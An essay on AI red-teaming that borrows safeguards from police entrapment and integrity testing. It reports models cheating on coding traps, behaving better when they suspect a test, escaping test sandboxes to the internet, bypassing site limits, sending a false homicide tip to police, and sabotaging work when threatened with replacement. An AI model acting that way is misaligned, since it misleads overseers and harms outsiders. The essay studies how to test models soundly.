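peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The comparison covers a single task, chosen because models were known to cheat on it, so even the baseline was a trap. The rest of the post gives some reason to take the result seriously. Across a wider set of traps, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, against about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet on an ordinary coding task with exploitable flaws, which nobody had built as a trap, it cheated too. peralice suspects that the newer model has mainly become better at leaving recognisable traps alone.

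Awareness of a test also reduced misconduct in the *AutoHoney* experiments. It is therefore hard to state a model's rate of misconduct without describing the test conditions. Courts face a similar difficulty when they ask whether an officer's offer was unexceptional, but they can't rerun the offer to find out.

### Models that suspect a test

Models now often suspect that they are being tested even when no one has told them, as Mythos 5 did when it reasoned that its targets were simulated. Testers can look for such suspicions in a model's written reasoning. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns, based on AISI's pre-release tests of models, that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

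A model may suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour, and Anthropic has tried to measure how often the suspicion affects what the model does. An investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviews transcripts of automated behavioural audits, and a judge scores each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. The Mythos 5.2 system card, the safety document Anthropic published with the model, reports that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

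cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, took these figures from the system card and complained that it gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour, in either direction or size. This is a fair complaint. Anthropic's published principles for Claude ask it to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and a model that did so could suspect every test without making the results any less reliable.

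The blackmail study gave an early sign that the effect can be large. In one version, Claude Opus 4 stated in its reasoning whether it thought the situation was real. It attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. The researchers did not control which conclusion it reached, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap.

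A propensity test is less informative if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Suppose a model suspects a test in 80% of test runs, and cheats in 5% of those runs and 40% of the others. The testers will measure a cheating rate of 12% (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40%). If the model almost never suspects a test in real use, it will cheat there at a rate close to 40%. Running the test more often only gives a more precise estimate of the 12%.

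A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation may make its behaviour worse as well as better, which makes the effect harder to correct for. A model that thinks its targets are simulated may attack them because it expects no real harm, as Mythos 5 appears to have done. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat undesired behaviour as important evidence, rather than dismiss it as play-acting, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Their results support this advice, because the model's claims about what was simulated were often unfounded.

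The same uncertainty makes progress hard to measure. Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested after the July incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models did better. The newer models may have benefited from improved training, or they may have noticed they were being evaluated. Either cause would be expected to produce good behaviour in a suspected test.

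This problem affects capability tests less. If a tester gets a model to produce a dangerous plan, the plan is just as usable whatever the model believed about the request. A failure is harder to interpret, because a model that suspects a test could deliberately do badly. Summerfield and colleagues' review contains limited evidence of this, since the researchers in a leading study had trained or instructed the models to underperform.

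### The arithmetic of persistence

Capability testers often make many attempts, and even a very reliable model will eventually fail if they make enough. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt to break a model's safeguards has an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. The chance reaches 50% at about 693 attempts and is over 99% after 5,000.

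| Attempts | p = 0.01% | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 99.3% | Over 99.9% |

A report that testers "broke" a model means little without the number of attempts. One success in five tries and one in 5,000 both show that the model can produce the output, but they suggest very different success rates. Failed attempts are also informative if the testers publish the count. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the success rate per attempt is probably below about 0.3%, because a higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time.

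A low compliance rate may still matter a great deal. If a million people make the same kind of request to a model that complies 0.1% of the time, about a thousand will get what they asked for. An attacker can also keep trying, at least until the company closes the account, so a capability tester who stopped after ten refusals would underestimate the risk.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that none affects another. Testers who learn from each refusal will do better than it predicts. Ten identical requests may do worse, because the model may refuse them all for the same reason. The formula also assumes that each attempt is made in a new session, where the model has no record of earlier ones. If a tester keeps pressing within one conversation, the attempts are not independent because the pressure builds up.

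Repeated requests have different significance in the two fields. When an officer asks the same man for the twentieth time, courts suspect instigation, because the earlier requests may have worn him down. A model starts its thousandth new session in the same position as its first, so a tester who gets a rare response that way has found it without wearing the model down. Twenty appeals in the same conversation are much more like the officer's repeated requests.

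A low average failure rate can mislead, because even a very rare failure is likely to occur somewhere across many test runs. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic found three in which Claude had reached the open internet from within the test. That is about one run in 47,000, and at that rate a developer that carries out 47,000 similar runs has a 63% chance of at least one incident.

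The incident rate was almost certainly not the same in every run. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed, and all four came from tests built by the same outside partner, with the same kind of misconfiguration. The chance of an incident was presumably much higher in the faulty tests and close to zero elsewhere. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. In AISI's test, where the internet connection was intentional, the model went out of bounds in 21% of runs. At that rate, five runs give a 69% chance of at least one incident, so persistence isn't needed to explain one.

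### The unintended actions that Anthropic reported in October

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed a further set of cases in which Claude had acted on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on somebody's server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
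- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
- using link-shortening services to get past limits on the model's own tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It judged the real-world impact to be minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the hacking tests. It withheld the organisations' names, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, but this makes its judgement harder for outsiders to check.

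The best-documented case is a false tip sent to the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, Anthropic was using Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model submitted a message suggesting that it had seen someone matching the description near the scene. The page did not describe a suspect, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

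Here too the set-up and the model both contributed. Anthropic told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. A model given a task on a page with a tip form is quite likely to fill it in. But the testers had not asked it to invent a witness. A careful person with the same instructions would have recognised that a false murder tip could do harm, even though the prohibitions didn't mention it.

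The tip did little damage because the police website marked it as spam and nobody forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic was lucky, since its own controls had not stopped the message. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that the police knew nothing about the tip until the company told them on 7 October. That was 81 days after the model had sent it.

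The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". It also said that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Those victims and families, like the outsiders harmed by police stings, had not agreed to take part in a test. If the tip had reached a detective, the delay would have given the detective plenty of time to waste work on it or question an innocent person.

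In most of the cases, Claude could not complete a task and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic calls this "persistence" (a different sense from a tester's repeated attempts) and said it was changing Claude's training to make this less likely. The murder tip does not fit this description well, because no restriction blocked the form. Better training against workarounds might not have prevented it, but a test environment with no connection to real websites would have.

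Anthropic therefore suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) also reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The suspension is to last until the company confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that monitors for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly get internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person.

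AISI had responded similarly to its July incident, pausing its highest-risk hacking tests. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them, and it was able to resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These precautions can make the tests less realistic. AISI had connected its models to the internet because real attackers have access to it, so a test without it may underestimate what a model can do. A closed imitation of the web may also give the model another reason to suspect that it is being tested.

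## Which safeguards transfer, and why

A rule made for undercover police is worth copying in AI testing only if the reason for it still applies. Some reasons concern harm to other people, and these apply whenever a test could hurt someone. Others concern the person the police tempt, the court that tries him or the evidence against him, and these are harder to apply to a model.

### Necessity and prior approval

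Police have to show that a crime is necessary because undercover work does harm even when it succeeds. In *The Place of Covert Surveillance in Democratic Societies*, a study based on 89 interviews with German police, prosecutors and judges, Ross points out that covert agents invade privacy and create mistrust. They can also disrupt confidential conversations, such as those between doctors and patients.

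A tester who gets a chatbot to break its developer's rules on swearing causes none of these harms, so requiring proof that the test is necessary would only add paperwork. The reason for the rule does apply when the output is itself illegal or the test could affect strangers.

But red-teamers often can't say in advance what they need, because they are looking for failures that nobody has thought of. Requiring them to exhaust milder methods first could also leave a dangerous fault undiscovered while the public was already using the model. A workable rule would require testers to justify a programme of tests as necessary, rather than each prompt, and would let them test a repair directly, since they usually have to.

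Prior approval gives the decision to someone other than the officer, who may want the case to succeed and so underestimate the harm to outsiders. AI testers have similar motives. An outside researcher gains attention from a dramatic failure, and a developer's own staff may be in a hurry to release the model. Neither is well placed to judge whether a hacking test with a live internet connection is worth the risk to strangers.

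It is hard to decide who should approve a test. A developer with that power could block its critics. A public body might take months over a model that its developer will soon replace. Approval therefore makes sense only for tests that could break the criminal law or affect outsiders. For tests inside a company, it could come from a separate team with no stake in the release date.

### Scope and absolute limits

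A specified scope tells a covert source which crimes he may commit. AI testers need a scope that covers the model's actions as well as their own. They build the model's environment and can decide what it can reach, whereas police have no such control over a suspect. A technical barrier would have done more than a longer list of forbidden actions to prevent the false murder tip in Philadelphia.

A narrow scope could defeat the purpose of exploratory tests. Testers can avoid this by limiting where a test's effects may reach, but not which prompts they try.

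Researchers should also write down beforehand what will count as a failure. Ross observes that covert agents help shape the criteria by which others judge their work, because they decide how to describe what they saw. Researchers who read a thousand transcripts and then decide what counts as misconduct have the same problem. They can still report unexpected findings, as long as they keep these separate from the failures they set out to count.

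Absolute limits exist because an official who weighs harms and benefits case by case, under pressure, can justify almost anything. The same reason applies equally to AI red-teaming, where no finding about a chatbot would justify seriously injuring a stranger.

British ministers objected to publishing a list of banned crimes because gangs could use it to unmask sources. Similarly, an AI model that learns from public documents that tests never involve real systems might take evidence that a system is real as a sign that the model is not being tested.

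Testers can reduce this problem without putting anyone at risk. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a post about Google DeepMind's tests of its own models, describes coding tasks that use the company's real internal research code. Any sabotage took place in a simulated environment and did not affect the code Google runs.

### What counts as instigation

In *The Concept of Entrapment* (2017), the philosophers Hill, McLeod and Tanyi separate three questions: whether entrapment occurred, whether the agent was wrong to do it, and whether the target is responsible for the act. They do so because it is hard to discuss what is wrong with entrapment if the word already implies wrongdoing. They compare entrapment with killing, which we can recognise without first deciding whether it was murder.

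Hill, McLeod and Tanyi (2022), in *What Is the Incoherence Objection to Legal Entrapment?*, set out five conditions for entrapment by the police:

1. An officer, or someone acting for one, plans for the target to commit an act.
2. The act is of a criminal type.
3. The officer procures it by solicitation, persuasion or incitement.
4. The officer intends that evidence could link the act to the target.
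5. The officer intends to make it possible to prosecute the target, or to threaten to.

The third condition matters most for AI testing. Procuring an act means influencing the target's will by communicating with them. Leaving cash where someone might steal it is not procurement, because it only provides an opportunity.

Most courts also ask whether the target would have committed the crime anyway, but the philosophers leave this question out of their definition. They point out that a crime depends on many things that did not procure it, including the existence of the criminal's parents. Leaving the question out makes their definition clearer, but testers can't use the definition to work out how a model would have behaved without the test, so they still need to ask the courts' question.

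The 2017 paper extends the definition to people who are not police and to acts that are not crimes, such as when a journalist lures a politician into an embarrassing boast. Red-teaming is closer to these cases than to a police sting. If we apply the definition to models, a tester who asks for a bomb plan procures it, but a tester who assigns ordinary work that happens to offer a chance to do wrong does not procure the wrongdoing.

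Google DeepMind's "honeypot" tests are of the second kind. In one, a Gemini model reviews a series of code changes, including an upgrade to the system that detects scheming by AI models. A model with bad aims could find an excuse to reverse the upgrade. The researchers planted no flaws in the code and relied on the opportunity the task provided.

### Fairness, the courts and the duty not to create crime

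It seems unfair to punish someone for giving in to a temptation that officials aimed at him and that most of his neighbours never faced. The unfairness depends largely on the punishment. When a model fails a test, its developer normally repairs it rather than punishing it, so the objection is much weaker.

The developer may have a complaint, however. If a company publishes a test in which a rival's model commits blackmail under extreme pressure, the rival may lose customers who wrongly assume that the model does this in ordinary use. Testers can treat developers fairly by giving every model the same scenario and telling readers how much pressure it involved.

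In *The Political Economy of Entrapment* (2005), the law professor Richard McAdams analyses stings economically. A sting benefits society if it stops or deters people who would otherwise have committed real crimes. Arresting someone who would never have met such an offer uses police time and a prison place without preventing a crime. Officials may still gain from the arrest, because it improves their figures or removes a political opponent. McAdams sees the entrapment defence as a way to discourage them from choosing such targets.

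AI testers have similar incentives, since a researcher who needs a striking result can keep raising the pressure until something fails. But a false alarm does much less harm in AI testing. The developer may waste some engineering time or make the model refuse a few more harmless requests, but nobody goes to prison. A missed fault may affect millions of users. The economic argument therefore supports pushing models harder than police should push people.

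Another reason for the entrapment defence is to protect the integrity of the courts, because a court that convicts an entrapped defendant endorses the state's misconduct. No court tries a model, so this reason has no direct counterpart in red-teaming. A similar objection would apply if a regulator provoked a failure and then fined the developer for it, because the government would be punishing a fault it had helped to cause.

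The duty not to create crime is harder to dismiss. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin thought it incoherent for an official to encourage what the law forbids. In Hill and colleagues' more careful version, the officer is trying to enforce the law against a person while getting that person to break it, and cannot do both at once. They conclude in their abstract that this objection covers every case of entrapment only if police have an absolute duty never to create crimes. Anyone who thinks police may provoke a small crime to prevent a much larger one will reject such a duty.

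Red-teaming can help a rule achieve its purpose, even though it looks incoherent in the same way as authorised crime by undercover agents. The developer trains the model to refuse requests for bomb plans, and the tester tries to make it comply. The rule against supplying such plans exists to keep them away from bombers, and a tester who obtains a plan in a secure setting, reports the fault and deletes the plan helps to do that.

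This answer doesn't work for CSAM, because making it is illegal even if nobody else sees it. The answer also fails when a test reaches outsiders. The Philadelphia police received a false report, whatever the testers had intended. The duty not to create crime therefore still applies to outputs that are illegal to make and to tests that can reach outsiders.

### The value of the evidence

Instigation can also make evidence useless. In 2003 the German government was trying to ban the far-right National Democratic Party for its extreme and racist rhetoric. Ross recounts that almost 15% of the party's leaders turned out to work for the intelligence services. One of them, whose public statements were central to the government's case, had been an informant for most of his 30 years in the party. The Federal Constitutional Court dismissed the case because it was almost impossible to tell how dangerous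 the party would have been without the infiltrators.

An invented example shows how the strength of an inducement affects the evidence. Suppose that 10% of the people in a group already commit a certain crime, and police offer everyone 20 times the usual price to commit it. This strong inducement makes 95% of the offenders fail the test, along with 80% of everyone else. Bayes' rule, which gives the new probability after a piece of evidence, puts the chance that someone who fails is an offender at:

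(0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.095 ÷ 0.815, or about 12%

The police have learned very little, because they started at 10%. If they instead offer the ordinary price, and 60% of the offenders and 5% of the others fail, the chance that someone who fails is an offender becomes 0.06 ÷ 0.105, or about 57%.

| In a group of 1,000 people | Strong inducement | Ordinary inducement |
|---|---|---|
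| Offenders who fail | 95 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Others who fail | 720 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Chance that a person who fails is an offender | 12% | 57% |
| Chance that a person who passes is an offender | 2.7% | 4.5% |

The strong inducement catches 35 more offenders, but also 675 more people who were not committing the crime. Prior suspicion does not solve this problem. If police had good reason to think that half the group were offenders, a failure under the ordinary offer would raise the probability that a person was an offender from 50% to 92%, while a failure under the strong offer would raise it only to 54%.

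In the bottom row of the table, the strong inducement is the better test, because a person who resists it is less likely to be an offender than one who resists the ordinary offer. Capability testers rely on the same logic, since a model that withstands the strongest attempts to get a bomb plan deserves more confidence than one that has only refused a polite request.

In a propensity test, the counterpart of an offender is a model that would misbehave in ordinary use. Testers can also try to estimate the other numbers. To simulate a model with bad aims, Google DeepMind's researchers gave Gemini models hidden goals, such as winning legal personhood for language models. The failure rate of these versions is only a rough guide to how often a bad model would fail (the 60% in the example), because a model given a goal may behave differently from one that acquired it in training.

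Testers can also remove an inducement to see how much it mattered. In another of Google DeepMind's tests, a model summarised a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing the model. According to *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, cut sabotage from 6.2% of runs to 0.2%. The first figure alone would greatly overstate how often the model sabotages work without that threat.

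Testers learn little from even a mild inducement if the scenario is unlike real use. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise testing a model by describing a situation and asking what it would do. In their example, the model reads that a newer version will replace it tomorrow and must say whether it will secretly copy itself. A working agent would have to pick out the same news from a stream of emails, lunch plans and fire-safety documents, and would have many more options than yes and no. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge that how well the answers predict an agent's behaviour is an open empirical question.

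### How hard a tester may push

A simple rule would let testers instigate freely in a capability test but require them to limit and disclose the inducement in a propensity test. Google DeepMind already separates the two. It measures what its models could do if someone deliberately misused them, while its scheming tests examine how the models behave when people try to get useful work out of them.

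Some tests don't fall clearly on either side. When GAO's investigators got past the models' refusals, they showed both that the models could produce a plan and that pressure could change their usual behaviour. The limit on inducement should therefore depend on what the testers want to conclude, whatever they call the test.

A fixed limit would also rule out some useful research. A hospital might want to know how a model behaves in an emergency, with lives at risk and no time to consult anyone. Testing this requires putting the model under heavy pressure, and the result would be good evidence about emergencies. A better rule for a propensity test is that the inducement should be no stronger than it would be in the situations the conclusion covers.

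Disclosure has to include the scenarios that produced no misconduct. Researchers who try 50 scenarios and publish only the one that led to blackmail have misled their readers about the model's tendencies, even if they describe that scenario accurately.

One of the Google DeepMind researchers gave a good argument against dismissing failures that depend on particular wording. If certain phrases easily set off bad behaviour, that is effectively a fault in the model, because people won't always avoid them in real use. This is a reason to run the tests and fix what they reveal, but it doesn't show how often the phrases come up. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* gives some sense of the difference by reporting that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when the automated tester was set to act as a red-teamer.

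A more basic objection is that real attackers also instigate. They lie, flatter and try again, and a bombing does the same harm however hard the bomber had to push the chatbot for help. The objection is right about deliberate misuse, and testers should push at least as hard there as an attacker would. It is much weaker for ordinary use. When an assistant sorts a company's email, nobody is normally trying to make it blackmail the boss, so a failure rate measured under attack doesn't apply.

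Testers can use the English courts' idea of an unexceptional opportunity by asking whether any realistic user or attacker would create the same pressure. An attacker might, for instance, plant false emails in an inbox to provoke the assistant that reads them. An elaborate scenario would then be realistic, but the result would show how easily outsiders can manipulate the assistant, not that it is likely to start blackmailing people by itself.

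### Random integrity tests

Public bodies sometimes test their own staff by staging a situation and secretly watching how they respond. The Parliament of Australia's *Integrity testing* describes typical scenarios such as handing a police officer a wallet full of cash or leaving valuables at a fake burglary. Some tests target a person under suspicion, while random tests may involve anyone.

Random integrity tests are a closer precedent for AI testing than stings are. A developer tests every model before release, even without a reason to suspect it. The developer mainly wants to find out how large a risk is, and a failure leads to a decision by the developer rather than a trial.

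The leading European case is *Cavca v. the Republic of Moldova* (European Court of Human Rights, 2025). Ivan Cavca ran a local office of Moldova's environmental inspectorate and had never faced disciplinary action. In 2019 an undercover tester illegally cut down a tree and offered him a bribe. Cavca refused and fined him. The tester returned with proof that he had paid the fine and, according to the government, Cavca then accepted his chainsaw. The inspectorate dismissed Cavca.

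The Court held that a random integrity test is not in itself entrapment. The authorities don't need to suspect a particular official, but they must show a risk of corruption in the group. The Court also said that judges must consider whether an official's behaviour reflected his attitude or was "unduly induced and therefore an unreliable basis" for discipline. The evidential reason therefore applies even where nobody faces a criminal conviction.

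In *It's Not a Trap* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Tilman Hoppe argues that testers may be more active in a disciplinary test than police may be in a criminal sting. He would allow repeated offers if the official doesn't clearly reject and report the first one, but not excessive bribes or emotional blackmail. The extra leeway makes sense as a matter of fairness, because losing a job is less serious than going to prison. But lower stakes don't make a response to a strong inducement better evidence of propensity, so AI testers can't use the same argument to justify more pressure in a propensity test.

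Moldovan law also limits the use of test results. A failed test can lead only to disciplinary action, and prosecutors can't use the evidence in a criminal trial. AI testing would benefit from a similar rule against presenting a result obtained under extreme pressure as the rate of misconduct under ordinary conditions.

Australian practice also requires a test to give the person an equal opportunity to pass or fail. A scenario in which a model's only choices are blackmail or being shut down is doubtful by this standard.

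Figures from integrity tests need the same caution as figures from AI tests. In New South Wales, police officers failed 37% of the 90 test operations carried out up to 1999, but those tests targeted people under suspicion, so the failure rate doesn't show how common corruption was across the force. New South Wales also treats the tester's liability separately from the design of the test. The NSW Parliament's *Police Legislation Further Amendment Bill 1996* proposed to make clear that testers' acts were not unlawful, even if they looked like invitations to break the law.

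The precedent is weakest on deterrence. According to Hoppe, the number of Moldovan officials who reported bribe offers rose from almost zero to several dozen when testing began in 2014, because any member of the public might now be a tester. Testing deters officials if they fear dismissal and can't tell a test from a real offer. A model that can recognise tests may behave well only during them.

Moldova requires public bodies to warn their staff that tests may happen. Warning an AI model in this way could ruin the result, as peralice's experiment with Fable 5.2 suggests. Even without a warning, the model may recognise from the scenario that it is being tested. *Evaluation Faking* (2025) built honeypots with varying amounts of evidence that they were tests, and looked in the models' written reasoning for signs of intent to fake good behaviour. A report on a propensity test should therefore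 describe any clues that it was a test, as well as the inducement.

### Records, review and consequences

United Nations guidance, which the European Court of Human Rights quotes in *Cavca*, recommends audio or video recordings of integrity tests to show that officials did not behave unfairly or coercively. Recording is easier in AI testing because software can save every message automatically. The log should include refusals and abandoned attempts, since a reader needs them to judge how much pressure the testers applied.

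The main argument against full records is that a complete log may contain illegal images or a usable plan for an attack, and a leak could do more harm than the test prevented. Testers can delete the worst material and keep a description of it, with the time, the model's version and the names of everyone who saw it. They will lose some detail, but an inspector could still reconstruct most of what happened.

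Independent review guards against agencies that mislead others about their own conduct, as MI5 did over Agent X. It should work better in AI testing than in policing, because a reviewer can often repeat the test on the same model. But the reviewer needs access to the version that was tested, and companies may withdraw old versions or restrict access to protect trade secrets. Developers should at least keep the tested version available until a review is complete.

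The people a test affects should also be able to challenge it. In Cavca's case, a judge decided without hearing from him that he had failed the test, and only his employer could appeal. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of his right to a fair hearing. An AI developer should have a similar chance to respond when an outside test could damage its business, but should not be able to veto publication.

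Breaking a rule must also have consequences, or people won't take the rule seriously. European courts may exclude evidence that the police obtained through incitement, but AI testing should not copy this. If a tester breaks the rules and discovers that a popular model gives usable instructions for a bomb, the developer has to fix the fault anyway. The penalty should fall on the tester, who might lose access to the model or, for serious harm, face prosecution. Other researchers should still use the result, but only for conclusions that the test conditions support.

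Severe penalties could discourage people from testing and from admitting mistakes. Anthropic found and disclosed many of its own incidents, and a company that expected a large fine for each one might search less carefully. The rules should therefore treat promptly reported accidents leniently and punish concealment or recklessness more severely.

| Safeguard | Does it transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
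| Necessity | In altered form | It matters when an output is illegal to make or a test could affect outsiders; elsewhere it mostly adds paperwork |
| Prior approval by someone else | In altered form | Testers may underestimate risks to others, but approval of every test would be slow and could silence critics |
| Specified scope | In altered form | It must also cover what the model can reach, preferably through technical barriers |
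| Absolute limits on harm | Fully | Strangers need the same protection from a test as from a police operation |
| No instigation, in a capability test | Not at all, if the test stays within the other limits | Testers need to know what a determined attacker could achieve |
| No instigation, in a propensity test | In altered form | Inducement must match the conditions that the conclusion covers, and testers must disclose it |
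| Records | Fully | Readers can't judge the pressure on a model without them, though testers may have to delete dangerous outputs |
| Independent review | Fully | Testers and developers may mislead others, and a reviewer can often repeat the test |
| Consequence for breach | In altered form | Penalties should fall on the tester, while developers still act on the finding |
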